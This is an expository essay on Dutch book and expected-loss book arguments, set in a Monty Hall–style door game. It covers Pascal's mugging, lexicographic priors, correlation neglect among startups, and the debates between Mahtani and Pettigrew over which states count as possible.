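The argument so far assumes that the bettor is risk-neutral and that the value he places on money rises in proportion to the amount. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) makes the same two assumptions and concedes that neither is realistic. The bets could instead be made in any quantity, as long as the bettor's utility, or how much an outcome is worth to him, rises in proportion to it. But the bet against the second bettor relies on the two assumptions more heavily than most Dutch books do, because it sets a very large gain against a small loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and risk aversion among the four major challenges to expected utility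 theory.

The table shows how much they matter here by comparing three people who all give A probability 0.02 after a opens. The first is risk-neutral. The second owns 100 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, so each further dollar is worth less to him, but his utility has no upper limit. For the third, a gain of x has a utility of 1 − exp(−x/100), which stays below 1 however large x is. For each person, the table gives the payout that the bookmaker has to exceed.

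| Loss if the car is behind B or C | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 98 | 169.1 | 459.2 |
| 10 | 490 | 17,363 | no payout is enough |

The man with logarithmic utility will risk any amount short of his entire wealth if the payout is large enough, but the payout he requires soon becomes enormous. He would want more than fifty quadrillion to risk half his wealth. The man with bounded utility will not risk more than about 2.02, whatever the payout.

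Both of them will accept small bets almost as readily as the risk-neutral man, because their utility is nearly a straight line over small amounts. For example, all three take an offer of 50 cents against 1 cent. So does anyone else whose utility rises smoothly with money. Risk aversion and bounded utility thus limit how much the bookmaker can take in one game, but she can still take something.

A bettor's indifference to small sums can protect him from the bookmaker if payouts are also capped. De Finetti and others wanted to keep the stakes low, because people may be anxious about a large bet or suffer for other reasons if they lose it. But Vineberg recalls that Ramsey had already noticed a "reluctance to bother with trifles". For example, a risk-neutral bettor might disbelieve any promise of more than 1,000 dollars and ignore any bet that he values at less than a cent. If he gives an impossible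 state a probability of one in a million, he values a 1,000-dollar ticket on it at a tenth of a cent and will not take it even for free. The bookmaker cannot exploit any probability below one in 100,000. The second bettor's 0.02 is far above that, so his indifference to small sums does not protect him.

### Pascal's mugging

An offer of a huge payout in an unlikely case will remind many readers of *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a dialogue between the philosopher Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magical powers and will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal, who has told the mugger that his utility is unbounded and that he does not believe in risk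 aversion, calculates an expected gain of almost 100 happy days and hands over the wallet.

The bookmaker uses the same method as the mugger. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to the dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld describes a gang who ask their victims for a probability and then set the reward to match it. If e is one in 10 quadrillion, the threshold (1 − e)/e is about 10 quadrillion, and the mugger offers a hundred times that.

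But Pascal insists to Arnauld that the mugger's story is "not impossible—just extremely improbable". If he is right, there is a possible state in which he gets his reward, so the deal may be foolish, but it is not a sure-loss book. The two cases look alike to the bettors, since the second bettor also believes he has a small chance of a large win, but there is no possible state in which he gets it.

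Arnauld tries to protect Pascal by having him plan for his own mistakes. In one simple model, half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he judges that a mugger is from the more honest half, he should roughly halve his estimate. He will then refuse an offer with an expected return of one and a half times the value of his wallet, but he will still accept the original offer of a hundred times. Arnauld concludes that such corrections change how large the reward must be, but that some rewards are still large enough. The same correction would do little for the second bettor. If he halved his 0.02 to allow for error, the bookmaker would only have to promise him more than 99.

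In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a more drastic remedy, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Anyone who did so would be safe from the mugger, and from bets on impossible states that he considers sufficiently unlikely. The cut-off is hard to choose, because some of the states he ignores may be possible. A sensible cut-off would also be too low to exclude a probability of 0.02.

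Pascal's first instinct is more promising. Before magic comes up, he gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with ten times the wallet's contents. When the mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that this is much less likely: "I doubt you even have that much money." Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, remarks that the mugger never objects to this reasoning.

To include this doubt in the formula, let r be the bettor's probability that the bookmaker would pay if he won, and suppose that he gets and loses nothing if she defaults. He now accepts a loss of 1 only if e × r × M > 1 − e. If the second bettor gives her a 90 percent chance of paying, her offer of 50 is too low, and she needs to promise more than 54.4. She can make up for the doubt by promising more if r is constant. If r falls as M rises, this may not be possible, because r × M may never exceed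 some limit, which then replaces K in the earlier bound.

Whether there is a limit depends on how quickly the doubt grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, argued that it grows too slowly under some formal versions of Occam's razor. In these versions, a hypothesis's probability depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a short program can describe an enormous number. In the post's notation, 3^^3 is already more than 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is far too long to write out. The promised reward can therefore increase much faster than its probability falls.

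A bookmaker in the door game can deal with the bettor's doubts more easily than the mugger, who cannot deposit 1,000 quadrillion happy days in advance. She can give the 50 to the host for safekeeping before he reveals the car. Since she is certain to get it back, this costs her at most a little interest.

### What the bookmaker has to know

To set up the bet after the host opens a, the bookmaker has to know that the car is not behind A. She does not need to know how likely the host is to open a when the car is behind B or C (2/3 and 1/3). The second bettor would lose exactly as much if the host tossed a coin to choose between the doors without the car, or if he favoured one of them nine times in ten.

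The bookmaker still has to know something about the world. Vineberg distinguishes a loss that a bookmaker can arrange just by examining a person's probabilities from one that requires superior factual knowledge. The woman who gave probability 0.6 both to rain and to no rain will lose to anyone who hears those two numbers. The second bettor will lose only to someone who also knows that this host never opens the door with the car. Whether that makes him irrational or merely ignorant is a separate question.

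The bookmaker needs only a rough idea of e. She can start with a payout of 1 and keep doubling it. The second bettor turns down 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then accepts 64. He loses 1, the same as he would have lost at 50. As long as A is impossible, promising too much costs her nothing, so she could also start with a million and win 1 from everyone who gives A a probability above one in a million. Some critics object that a Dutch book requires a bookmaker who knows what the agent believes. Catonini and Lanzani reply that she may find the right bets by trial and error. They add that in a financial market the agent may choose the losing combination himself, without any bookmaker. If tickets on all three doors were on sale after a opened, the second bettor would willingly buy one on A for less than 2 cents per dollar of prize.

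A real bettor might grow suspicious of a bookmaker who kept doubling her offer, and wonder what she knew about A. Catonini and Lanzani's framework rules this out, because an agent's beliefs depend only on the contingency he is in and not on the bets he hears about. A bettor who learned from the offers might lower e, his probability for A, with each one. He would escape if e fell faster than the payout rose, and otherwise he would only delay his loss.

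### When the bookmaker may be wrong

Now suppose that the bookmaker is not completely sure about the host and gives A a probability of q after a opens. She expects to win 1 with probability 1 − q and to pay M with probability q, so her average profit by her own lights is

(1 − q) − q × M = 1 − q × (M + 1)

If she sets M at the agent's threshold of (1 − e)/e, then M + 1 equals 1/e and her expected profit is 1 − q/e, which is positive only if q is smaller than e. (In practice she has to promise slightly more, or he will decline.) Against the second bettor, she expects to make 1 if she is certain that A is impossible, 0.5 if she gives it a probability of 0.01, and nothing if she gives it 0.02. If she gives it 0.05, she expects to lose 1.5 and should look for a bet on the other side.

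If the bookmaker has any doubt that the state is impossible, her payout must lie between (1 − e)/e, above which the bettor accepts, and (1 − q)/q, above which the bookmaker loses money on average. For e = 0.02 and q = 0.001, the range is 49 to 999. The offer of a million, which cost her nothing when she was certain, would now lose her 999 on average. If q is close to e, the range is narrow, and she needs to know the bettor's probability fairly accurately.

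The bettor is therefore certain to lose only if the state really is impossible. If the host slips and opens the door with the car once in a thousand games, wherever the car is, and the bookmaker offers her 50-to-1 bet at every door, the second bettor wins 50 in that one game and loses 1 in each of the other 999. He loses an average of 0.949 per game at each position of the car, so the bets are still an expected-loss book, though no longer a sure-loss book. If the host slipped three times in a hundred, the second bettor would instead gain an average of 0.53 per game, and his probability of 0.02 would have been too low.

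Catonini and Lanzani prove that a bookmaker whose own likelihoods are somewhat wrong can still construct an expected-loss book if her error is small compared with her disagreement with the agent. They measure the error by ratios of likelihoods. Their guarantee covers a bookmaker who misjudges how often the host opens a when the car is behind B. It does not cover one who wrongly believes that he never opens a when the car is behind A, because the ratio of even 0.001 to 0 is not finite. Whether she still profits depends on how often he opens a in that case and on how much she has promised.

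## What does misweighting cost on average?

When door A opens, the bookmaker offers the first bettor a bet that pays him 3 if the car is behind C and costs him 2 if it is behind B. He thinks B and C are equally likely, so he values the bet at 1/2 and accepts. Catonini and Lanzani give matching bets for when B or C opens.

| Door opened | Car behind A | Car behind B | Car behind C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
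| a | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| b | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| c | −2 | +3 | 0 |

He may win any of these bets, so his loss is not certain. But if the car is behind B, for example, the host opens a twice as often as c, and the bettor's average payoff is

2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 3 = −1/3

The average is also −1/3 if the car is behind A or C, so the three bets are an expected-loss book. The first bettor would also turn down the reverse bets, which would earn him an average of 1/3 wherever the car is.

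An unusual prior cannot justify all three of his beliefs. His belief after a would be correct if he had started out thinking C twice as likely as B. After b, he would need to have thought A twice as likely as C, and after c, B twice as likely as A. Each opinion is possible on its own, but nobody can hold all three, because B would then have to be eight times as likely as itself.

### Why the other doors matter

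The average includes what a bettor would have won or lost if the host had opened c, which may seem irrelevant to him once he has seen the host open a. Catonini and Lanzani give three reasons why the average might still matter.

There may be many bettors. Suppose the car is behind B and 900 people play, with a separate draw of the secret door for each. About 600 see door a open and lose 2 each, and about 300 see door c open and win 3 each. Together they lose about 300, although about a third of them make a profit.

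Such a crowd can lose on average even if nobody in it is wrong about the host. Suppose a third of the people start with probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7 for A, B and C, another third with 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, and the rest with 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. All of them update with the true likelihoods. Whichever door opens, two of the three groups come to think the closed doors equally likely and take the bet, and the other group declines. The crowd loses an average of 2/9 per person wherever the car is. No set of bets could make one group alone lose on average wherever the car is. The first group, for instance, takes the bets at a and b, and makes an average profit of 1 if the car is behind A. Catonini and Lanzani conclude that a population with divided priors is at a disadvantage. They expect such divisions when people face the same problem repeatedly and do not share their experiences.

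This argument requires the bookmaker to fix one bet for each contingency, whatever the other bettors have seen. If she could use everyone's evidence at once, she could exploit people who had made no mistake and shared a prior. Suppose two bettors with the uniform prior and the true likelihoods are betting on the same car, and one sees door a open while the other sees door b open. The first gives C a probability of 1/3 and the second gives it 2/3. The bookmaker buys a one-dollar ticket on C from the first for 34 cents, sells one to the second for 66 cents, and keeps 32 cents wherever the car is. Chen, Lehrer and colleagues studied such books in 2015. Catonini and Lanzani's definition excludes these books because the profit comes from knowing more than either bettor.

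The average also matters to a single bettor who plays many times. After one game, the first bettor has one chance in three of being ahead. After 100 games he has about one chance in fifteen, and after 1,000 games less than one in 100,000. This assumes he never revises his model. If he found out after each game where the car had been, he could notice that he was losing twice as often as he won.

Finally, the bookmaker can offer all three bets before any door opens, agreeing that only the one for the opened door will count. The bettor then does not know which bet he will end up with, so he should care about the average over doors. The first bettor can study the whole package and still want it, because for each position of the car he calculates an average gain of 1/2 from his own likelihoods, when the true average is a loss of 1/3. The package therefore avoids the objection, raised by critics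 of traditional Dutch books, that a person who saw all the bets together would notice the trap.

### Ranked priors

Catonini and Lanzani's Theorem 2 identifies the agents who are safe from every expected-loss book. It keeps the support condition, so it concerns only agents who believe in possible states. For them, the following are equivalent:

1. The agent's beliefs are those he would reach from some lexicographic prior by applying Bayes' rule with the true likelihoods.
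2. The odds he gives to any two states, once corrected for the evidence, agree across all contingencies.
3. He will not accept any expected-loss book.

A *lexicographic prior* is a ranked list of probability distributions in which each state has positive probability in exactly one distribution. The agent uses the first distribution until the evidence rules out every state in it. He then applies Bayes' rule to the next distribution that includes a state that is still possible. If the first distribution includes every state, the list has only one entry and is an ordinary prior.

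The list matters when something happens that the agent thought impossible. Suppose a bettor is certain that the car is behind A, and the host tosses a coin in front of him that has nothing to do with the car. If a opens, the bettor has to choose new probabilities. Suppose he would give B a probability of 0.9 after heads and C a probability of 0.9 after tails. Bayes' rule does not forbid this, because applying it would require dividing by zero in both cases. But after heads he will accept a bet that pays him 1 if the car is behind B and costs him 2 if it is behind C, and after tails he will accept the opposite bet. His average payoff is −1/3 under B, −1/6 under C and 0 under A.

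With a lexicographic prior, he could choose any second distribution, but he would have to use the same one after heads and after tails. His odds of B against C would then be the same in both cases, so he would not accept both bets.

Under the theorem, even a bettor with a foolish prior, such as one who starts out 98 percent sure of A for no reason, is safe from every expected-loss book if he updates with the true likelihoods. He may lose a lot of money, but there is at least one position of the car for which any bets he accepts will pay him something on average. Catonini and Lanzani can therefore say what is wrong with the first bettor's posterior without saying which prior he should have had.

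### Testing the odds

The second condition of Theorem 2 gives a way of checking beliefs without knowing where they came from. Catonini and Lanzani define the *discounted odds* of state s against state s′ in contingency h as

[probability of s in h ÷ p(h|s)] ÷ [probability of s′ in h ÷ p(h|s′)]

Dividing the posterior by the true likelihoods removes the effect of the evidence and leaves the odds that the agent must have started with if he updated correctly.

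| Door opened | States compared | First bettor's odds | Odds from the evidence | Discounted odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | B against C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| b | C against A | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| c | A against B | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The comparisons run from B to C, from C to A and from A back to B. If all three came from one prior, their product would be 1, since it compares B with itself. For the first bettor, the product is 1/8. The second condition, which Catonini and Lanzani call complete coherence, requires a product of 1 around every such loop.

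For a bettor who gives B a probability of x when a opens, and follows the same pattern at the other doors, each of the discounted odds is x/(2(1 − x)). Their product is 1 only if x = 2/3, the correct value. Any other x between 0 and 1 still protects him from a certain loss, but not from a loss on average. The agent who misapplies the original Monty Hall puzzle does worse than the first bettor. If he gives the secret door a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, whichever of the two closed doors it is, he arrives at x = 4/9. Each of his discounted odds is then 0.4, and their product is 0.064.

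An agent can fail the test without having had a prior. In an earlier version of the fireworks example, there is no Murphy's law. The buses to the square, the marina and the park come round in that order, at a rate unrelated to the fireworks. Larry takes the first one that comes, so he has nothing to decide beforehand and needs no opinion about where the fireworks are. If he arrives and finds nothing, he regrets not leaving home earlier and gives a probability of 3/4 to the place where the previous bus went. He is imagining a connection between the evidence and the state, whereas the first bettor overlooked one. He will then accept a bet that wins him 9 if the fireworks are at that place and loses him 10 if they aren't. Wherever the fireworks are, he has one chance in three of reaching each of the other two places. He wins the bet at one and loses it at the other, so he loses 1/3 on average.

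A wrong model can sometimes pass the test. Consider a bettor with a uniform prior who thinks the host has a preference for c. He gives the following likelihoods:

| Car is behind | Host opens a | Host opens b | Host opens c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

His discounted odds round the loop are 3/4, 5/3 and 4/5, which multiply to 1. His posteriors match those of someone who uses the true likelihoods but starts out thinking that C is more likely than B and B is more likely than A. A bookmaker who waits until a door opens cannot build an expected-loss book against him.

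She can do so if she also bets with him at the start, when he reveals that his prior is uniform. Her first bet wins him 12 if the car is behind B and costs him 11 if it is behind C. If a opens, she offers a second bet that costs him 20 under B and wins him 32 under C. He accepts the first bet because of his uniform prior, and the second because he by then gives B a probability of 0.6. His average payoff is −4/3 under B, −1/3 under C and 0 under A. According to Catonini and Lanzani's abstract, Theorem 2 requires the correct data-generating process. More precisely, it requires beliefs that the correct process could have produced from some prior, a condition that leaves less room for error the more often the agent has to bet.

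### Why Theorem 2 holds

Suppose an agent has an ordinary prior and updates with the true likelihoods. There are two ways to work out what he should expect from all the bets he accepts:

Σ P(h) × (his value for the bet in h) = Σ prior of s × (average payoff in s)

The left side sums over contingencies, where P(h) is his prior probability of h, and the right side sums over states. He accepts only bets that he values above zero, so the left side is positive if he accepts any bet in a contingency with positive probability. In an expected-loss book, none of the averages on the right is positive, so their sum is not positive either. An agent of this kind therefore never accepts such a book.

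The two sides are equal only because his posteriors come from the true likelihoods. For the first bettor, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is −1/3.

With a lexicographic prior, the first step is to show that an agent who accepted an expected-loss book would have no bets in the contingencies where he uses the first distribution on the list. Once those contingencies are excluded, the same reasoning applies to the second distribution, and so on down the list.

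One can also recover a prior from beliefs that pass the odds test, by giving some state a weight of 1 and using the discounted odds to find the other weights. If the discounted odds around every loop multiply to 1, the weights do not depend on the order in which the states are compared, and dividing them by their total gives the prior. Two states whose discounted odds are zero or infinite belong to different distributions on the list.

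If some loop does not multiply to 1, the bookmaker can follow it round and place a bet at each step. For the first bettor, Catonini and Lanzani's construction begins with a bet in which he loses 1 if a opens and the car is behind B. To get him to accept, the bookmaker lets him win 1.01 if a opens and the car is behind C. She recovers this by having him lose 1.01 if the car is behind C and b opens, which happens twice as often. To get him to accept that, she lets him win 1.02 if b opens and the car is behind A, and so on.

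| Door opened | Car behind A | Car behind B | Car behind C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | −1 | +1.01 |
| b | +1.02 | 0 | −1.01 |
| c | −1.02 | +1.03 | 0 |

If the unit is a dollar, he values each of these bets at half a cent. He loses an average of 32 to 34 cents, depending on where the car is.

### When the bookmaker's likelihoods are also wrong

The bets in the last table are a good choice for the bookmaker if she doesn't know exactly how the host behaves. She believes that he opens a two times in three when the car is behind B, but she makes a profit under B as long as he opens it more than about 50.7 percent of the time. With the bets of 3 and −2, he would have to open it more than 60 percent of the time.

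Catonini and Lanzani's Proposition 1 generalizes this. Suppose an agent's discounted odds multiply to r, a number below 1, around a loop of n different states. Let p be the bookmaker's likelihoods and p̂ the true ones. For any δ above zero, however small, she can find an expected-loss book that still works if

[p̂(h|s) ÷ p̂(h′|s)] ÷ [p(h|s) ÷ p(h′|s)] < (1/r)^(1/n) − δ

for every state s and every pair of contingencies h and h′. In words, she may be wrong about how much likelier one piece of evidence is than another, by a factor of up to almost the nth root of 1/r. For the first bettor, r is 1/8 and n is 3, so the limit is just under 2.

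This is a generous margin. The bookmaker believes that the host favours one door by 2 to 1 at each position of the car, but she can still profit if he favours it only very slightly. Against this bettor, she only needs to know which of the two doors the host opens more often. The margin is 2.5 for the agent with x = 4/9, but only about 1.08 for someone who gives B a probability of 0.65 when a opens, so only a bookmaker with an accurate model can be sure of beating a bettor who is nearly right. A longer loop with the same r also reduces the margin, because the bookmaker has to spread the discrepancy over more bets.

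The guarantee still depends on her knowing which likelihoods are zero. In the door game, though, a rare slip by the host would hardly change her average profit, because these bets, unlike her bet against the second bettor, pay nothing if the car is behind the open door.

### Correlation neglect in venture capital

Catonini and Lanzani's startup, which treats its milestones as independent, is another case of correlation neglect. A good firm passes the first milestone with probability 2/3, and each later one with probability 3/4 after a pass and 1/2 after a miss. A bad firm misses the first milestone with probability 2/3, and each later one with probability 3/4 after a miss and 1/2 after a pass.

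The startup thinks that a good firm passes each milestone with probability 2/3 and a bad firm with probability 1/3, regardless of what happened before. It initially gives itself a 1/2 probability of being good. It does not realize that a run of passes or misses comes partly from momentum, so it reads too much into such runs. A bookmaker needs only two of the possible records after four milestones to build an expected-loss book.

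| Record | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Startup's belief that it is good | Correct belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass, miss, miss, pass | 1/24 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Four passes | 9/32 | 1/24 | 16/17 | 27/31 |

A good firm is worth 2/3 and a bad one 1/3. After the mixed record, a venture capitalist offers to buy the firm for 0.51. The owners sell because they think it is worth 0.50 on average, but with correct beliefs they would value it at 0.524. Selling loses them 0.157 if the firm is good and gains them 0.177 if it is bad.

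After four passes, the investor offers a cheap loan instead. It saves the startup 0.01, but if the firm turns out to be bad, the investor takes half of it, which is worth 1/6. The startup then loses 0.157 overall. It thinks there is only one chance in 17 of this and accepts, for an expected gain of about 0.0002. The correct probability is 4/31, or more than twice as high, and makes the loan a bad deal. (To settle such a contract, the parties can wait and see whether the firm passes more or fewer than half of its milestones over a long period.)

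Here are the average numbers of firms with each record, out of 9,600 good firms and 9,600 bad ones, and what those firms gain or lose in total.

| | Good firms | Bad firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale after the mixed record | 400 firms, −62.7 | 300 firms, +53.0 |
| Loan after four passes | 2,700 firms, +27.0 | 400 firms, −62.7 |
| Total | −35.7 | −9.7 |

The investor profits from good firms by buying some of them too cheaply, and from bad firms by lending to those that had a lucky start. Both groups lose on average, so she doesn't need to know how common good firms are. The startup's discounted odds of good against bad are 0.75 after the mixed record and about 2.37 after four passes, but they would be equal if it used a single prior. The ratio of the first to the second is 81/256 and the loop has two steps, so by Proposition 1 some expected-loss book would still work if her own likelihood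 ratios were wrong by a factor of up to nearly 16/9.

The startup can keep its wrong model even with long-run data, although economists often argue that such data will contradict a wrong model. As the milestones accumulate, the startup's belief converges to the truth, whether the firm is good or bad. Good firms also pass two thirds of their milestones in the long run, as the model predicts. According to Catonini and Lanzani, these two facts are enough for the startup to keep its model under essentially all existing theories of which misspecifications persist. But the investor makes her offers after four milestones, when the startup's belief is still wrong, and she can repeat them with every new firm that reaches that point.

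A good startup will pass three quarters of the milestones that follow a pass, but only half of those that follow a miss. Its owner could discover the mistake by tracking both figures, which would show that the milestones are not independent. But the model gives the owner no reason to track them, since it implies that the order of passes and misses is irrelevant.

### Trade between people who disagree

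The startup and the investor both expect to profit from the same contract. Economists have written a lot about when this can happen. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) considered traders who have already made every exchange that benefits them all. They proved that private information arriving afterwards gives the traders no new reason to trade, even though it generally leaves them with different beliefs.

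Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that traders start with the same prior beliefs. Morris (1994) dropped this assumption in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*. The traders in his model have beliefs about both the state and the signals they may receive. Morris calls their beliefs concordant if they agree on the probability of every signal given every state, even if they disagree about the states (as explained in Zhang's 2011 slides on the paper). If the traders have already made all the worthwhile trades that depend on the state alone, concordance is the condition under which no further trade would appeal to all of them before the signals arrive.

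Catonini and Lanzani point out that Morris's model coincides with theirs if there are two risk-neutral traders, money is the only good and evidence arrives once. Two such traders have a reason to bet on the state alone unless they have the same prior. If they do have the same prior, Morris's result implies that they can find a trade both expect to profit from if and only if they disagree about the likelihoods. The first bettor and a bookmaker with a uniform prior are an example.

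By Theorem 2, the trade can be chosen so that both sides expect to gain without relying on the prior they share. With the bets of 3 and −2, the bookmaker expects to gain 1/3 at each position of the car, and the bettor expects to gain 1/2 after each door. But only one of them can be right about the host. If he did toss a fair coin to choose between the doors without the car, the bettor would gain 1/2 on average wherever the car was, and the bookmaker's model would be wrong.

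*Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, a later paper on zero-sum trading, likewise finds that the direction of trade follows the traders' disagreements rather than their private information.

A bookmaker's task is easier if she relies on her own prior. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, describes an outsider who receives no signal and offers bets to people who do. She succeeds if her expected profit is positive under her own joint probabilities for states and signals. When the bets concern only the state, Morris uses Farkas' lemma to show that she can find a profitable set of bets unless everyone's posterior matches the one she would reach from the same signal.

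Such a bookmaker could therefore target people who understand the host perfectly but started with a different opinion about where the car is. Suppose her prior is uniform, and she offers the bets of 3 and −2 to someone who began with 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7 for A, B and C. He takes the bets at a and b, and her average profit is 2/9 by her own probabilities. But if the car is behind A, as he thought most likely, she loses an average of 1. She can be sure of an average profit wherever the car is only if no single prior could produce the agent's beliefs under the true likelihoods.

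## Who decides which states are impossible?

The second bettor loses because the bookmaker knows something about the host that he doesn't. But people who know more can often win money from people who know less, even if the losers reasoned well. Suppose a bookmaker peeks behind the doors after door A opens and sees the car behind C. She can sell a dollar ticket on B for 66 cents to someone with the correct probabilities, (0, 2/3, 1/3). The ticket is worthless, but the buyer isn't irrational. The second bettor pays far less for a worthless ticket on A, and he may be just as blameless.

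Hájek has a partial answer. A bookmaker who knows how every bet will turn out can beat a coherent person in the actual circumstances, but she can't make him lose "come what may". The ticket on B would have paid if the car had been behind B, and the host could have opened door a in that case too. The ticket on A could have paid only if the host had broken his procedure. This separates the two buyers, provided that A is not one of the ways things might have turned out, and that assumption still needs to be justified.

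### Sure loss relative to a set of states

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, uses a theorem of de Finetti's that shows how much depends on this choice. Pick any set of states. For each state, write 1 for every claim that is true in it and 0 for every claim that is false. This list of ones and zeros is the state's truth-value assignment. A person will accept bets that lose money in every state of the set if and only if his probabilities are not a weighted average of the set's truth-value assignments. (In geometry, the weighted averages of some points form their convex hull.)

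In the door game, the claims are that the car is behind A, that it is behind B and that it is behind C. The assignments for the three states are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second bettor's probabilities are a weighted average of these:

(0.02, 0.66, 0.32) = 0.02 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.66 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.32 × (0, 0, 1)

He is therefore safe relative to {A, B, C}. He is not safe relative to {B, C}, because every average of the assignments for B and C has zero as its first entry.

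One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose a person's probabilities are such an average, and he trades tickets at prices equal to those probabilities. His average result over the states, using the same weights, is zero, so he can't lose in every state.

For the other half, the bookmaker looks for the weighted average closest to the bettor's probabilities. For the second bettor and {B, C}, this is (0, 0.67, 0.33). She subtracts it from his probabilities and uses the differences, (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), as stakes. He buys 0.02 of a dollar ticket on A and sells 0.01 of a ticket on each of B and C, at his own prices. He then loses 0.0006 if the car is behind B or C and would win 0.0294 if it were behind A. Scaled up, he stands to win 49 or lose 1. The unscaled loss of 0.0006 is the square of the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The general recipe therefore gives the bet at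 the second bettor's threshold, and the bookmaker has to improve it only slightly for him to accept.

Here is how three bettors fare relative to three sets of states.

| States in the set | Correct belief (0, 2/3, 1/3) | First bettor (0, 1/2, 1/2) | Second bettor (0.02, 0.66, 0.32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | safe | safe | safe |
| B and C | safe | safe | certain loss |
| C only | certain loss | certain loss | certain loss |

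In the bottom row, the bookmaker has peeked. If C is the only state that counts, anyone less than certain of C faces a sure loss, which shows only that he doesn't know where the car is.

Catonini and Lanzani use the middle row because they go by the host's actual procedure, whether or not the agent understands it. Their bookmaker and the agent have both seen only that a is open. The bookmaker's advantage is that she better understands how the host behaves.

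The choice of set matters much less for the first bettor. He is safe relative to every set that includes both B and C, so a bookmaker could call his loss certain only by leaving out a state that really is possible.

### Orwell and Blair

In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Anna Mahtani argues that no choice of the set of possible states lets a Dutch book prove anything about rationality. One of her examples uses the name "George Orwell", which was the pen name of Eric Blair. On the standard view of names, both names refer to the same man in every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way things could really have been.

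Suppose a reader gives probability 0.8 to the claim that Orwell is Blair. She then considers it fair to take 80 pence now and pay back a pound if the claim is true. If she makes this bet, she loses 20 pence in every metaphysically possible world. But the loss is not certain across the worlds she can't rule out, because for all she has read, they were two different men, and then she would keep the 80 pence. Hájek makes the same point about the claim that water is H2O. A rational person may doubt it, and may even have to before seeing the evidence, although any bet against it is bound to lose.

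Mahtani describes several other ways to define a sure loss. Some philosophers count only the worlds in which the person has the beliefs she actually has. Suppose a woman gives rain a probability of 0.5 but is only 90 percent sure that this is her probability. She will accept 90 cents in return for paying a dollar if her probability for rain is 0.5. She loses 10 cents in every world that counts, so she is open to a Dutch book under this definition. One could also count every way of assigning meanings to the names and predicates in a sentence. "Orwell is Blair" is false under some of these assignments, so the reader again does not face a sure loss.

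Mahtani considers three things a defender of Dutch books might do with these readings, one of which is to combine them. If a person is irrational whenever at least one reading makes her loss certain, then nearly everyone is irrational, because one possible reading counts only the actual world. If she is irrational only when every reading makes her loss certain, then nobody is, because for some pairs of readings no one is certain to lose under both.

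Another option is to accept every reading and give "irrational" a separate sense for each. The reader who doubts that Orwell is Blair would then be irrational in one sense but not in another. Mahtani replies that this makes the word meaningless, and that it would be clearer to say which kind of Dutch book the person is vulnerable to.

The remaining option is to pick one reading as correct. Choosing the reading under which the fewest people count as irrational doesn't help, since nobody may count as irrational under it, and several readings may tie. A more natural approach is to choose the reading under which the people who seem irrational count as irrational. But anyone who disagrees about those people can reject the reading, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Mahtani concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality, including the laws of probability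 and conditionalization.

The door game fits her argument well. Someone who thinks the second bettor is ignorant will insist on {A, B, C}, and someone who thinks he is irrational will insist on {B, C}. The theorem is true of both sets and gives no reason to prefer either. The bookmaker will make her profit whether the bettor is called ignorant or irrational.

### What the bettor's evidence leaves open

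Pettigrew counts a world as possible if the agent has not ruled it out. His argument starts from what a Dutch book shows, rather than from a list of irrational people. A Dutch book shows that a person has accepted bets when refusing them would have left her better off in every world that counts. If refusing is better in every world she has not ruled out, she can tell that accepting is a mistake. The actual world alone would be the wrong set, because a rational person may fail to choose what is in fact best. So would the set of all metaphysically possible worlds, because she may not know which worlds those are. Pettigrew takes this idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1967 called the worlds a person has not ruled out personally possible.

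Mahtani's opponent could still reject this account of rationality. But it is an account of choice in general, and someone can accept it before forming any view about the second bettor.

On this account, the verdict on him depends on whether he knows how the host chooses a door, which the door game has so far left unspecified. Suppose nobody has told him, and he allows for a slip because he has seen hosts make them in other games. Then his evidence leaves A possible, his loss is not certain given that evidence, and his mistake is ignorance. Now suppose he has read the host's instructions and knows that the host always follows them, but still gives A a probability of 0.02. His evidence rules out A, and he accepts a bet that loses in every state it leaves possible. Catonini and Lanzani's test gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on what the host actually does.

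Agents in economic models of misspecified learning are usually like the bettor who has not seen the instructions. They don't know the true process, so they may still consider a state possible even if it is impossible under that process.

If a state counted as open whenever a person gave it positive probability, nobody could fail the test. Sinan Dogramaci has raised a similar worry about rules based on personal possibility. Pettigrew answers that ruling out a state and setting a probability are separate processes, and that one can go wrong without the other. Pettigrew has proved the formula (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times in logic classes, so he has ruled out every world where it is false. If his confidence in it dropped to 0.5, he would be irrational by his own standard. The bettor who has read the instructions is in the same position.

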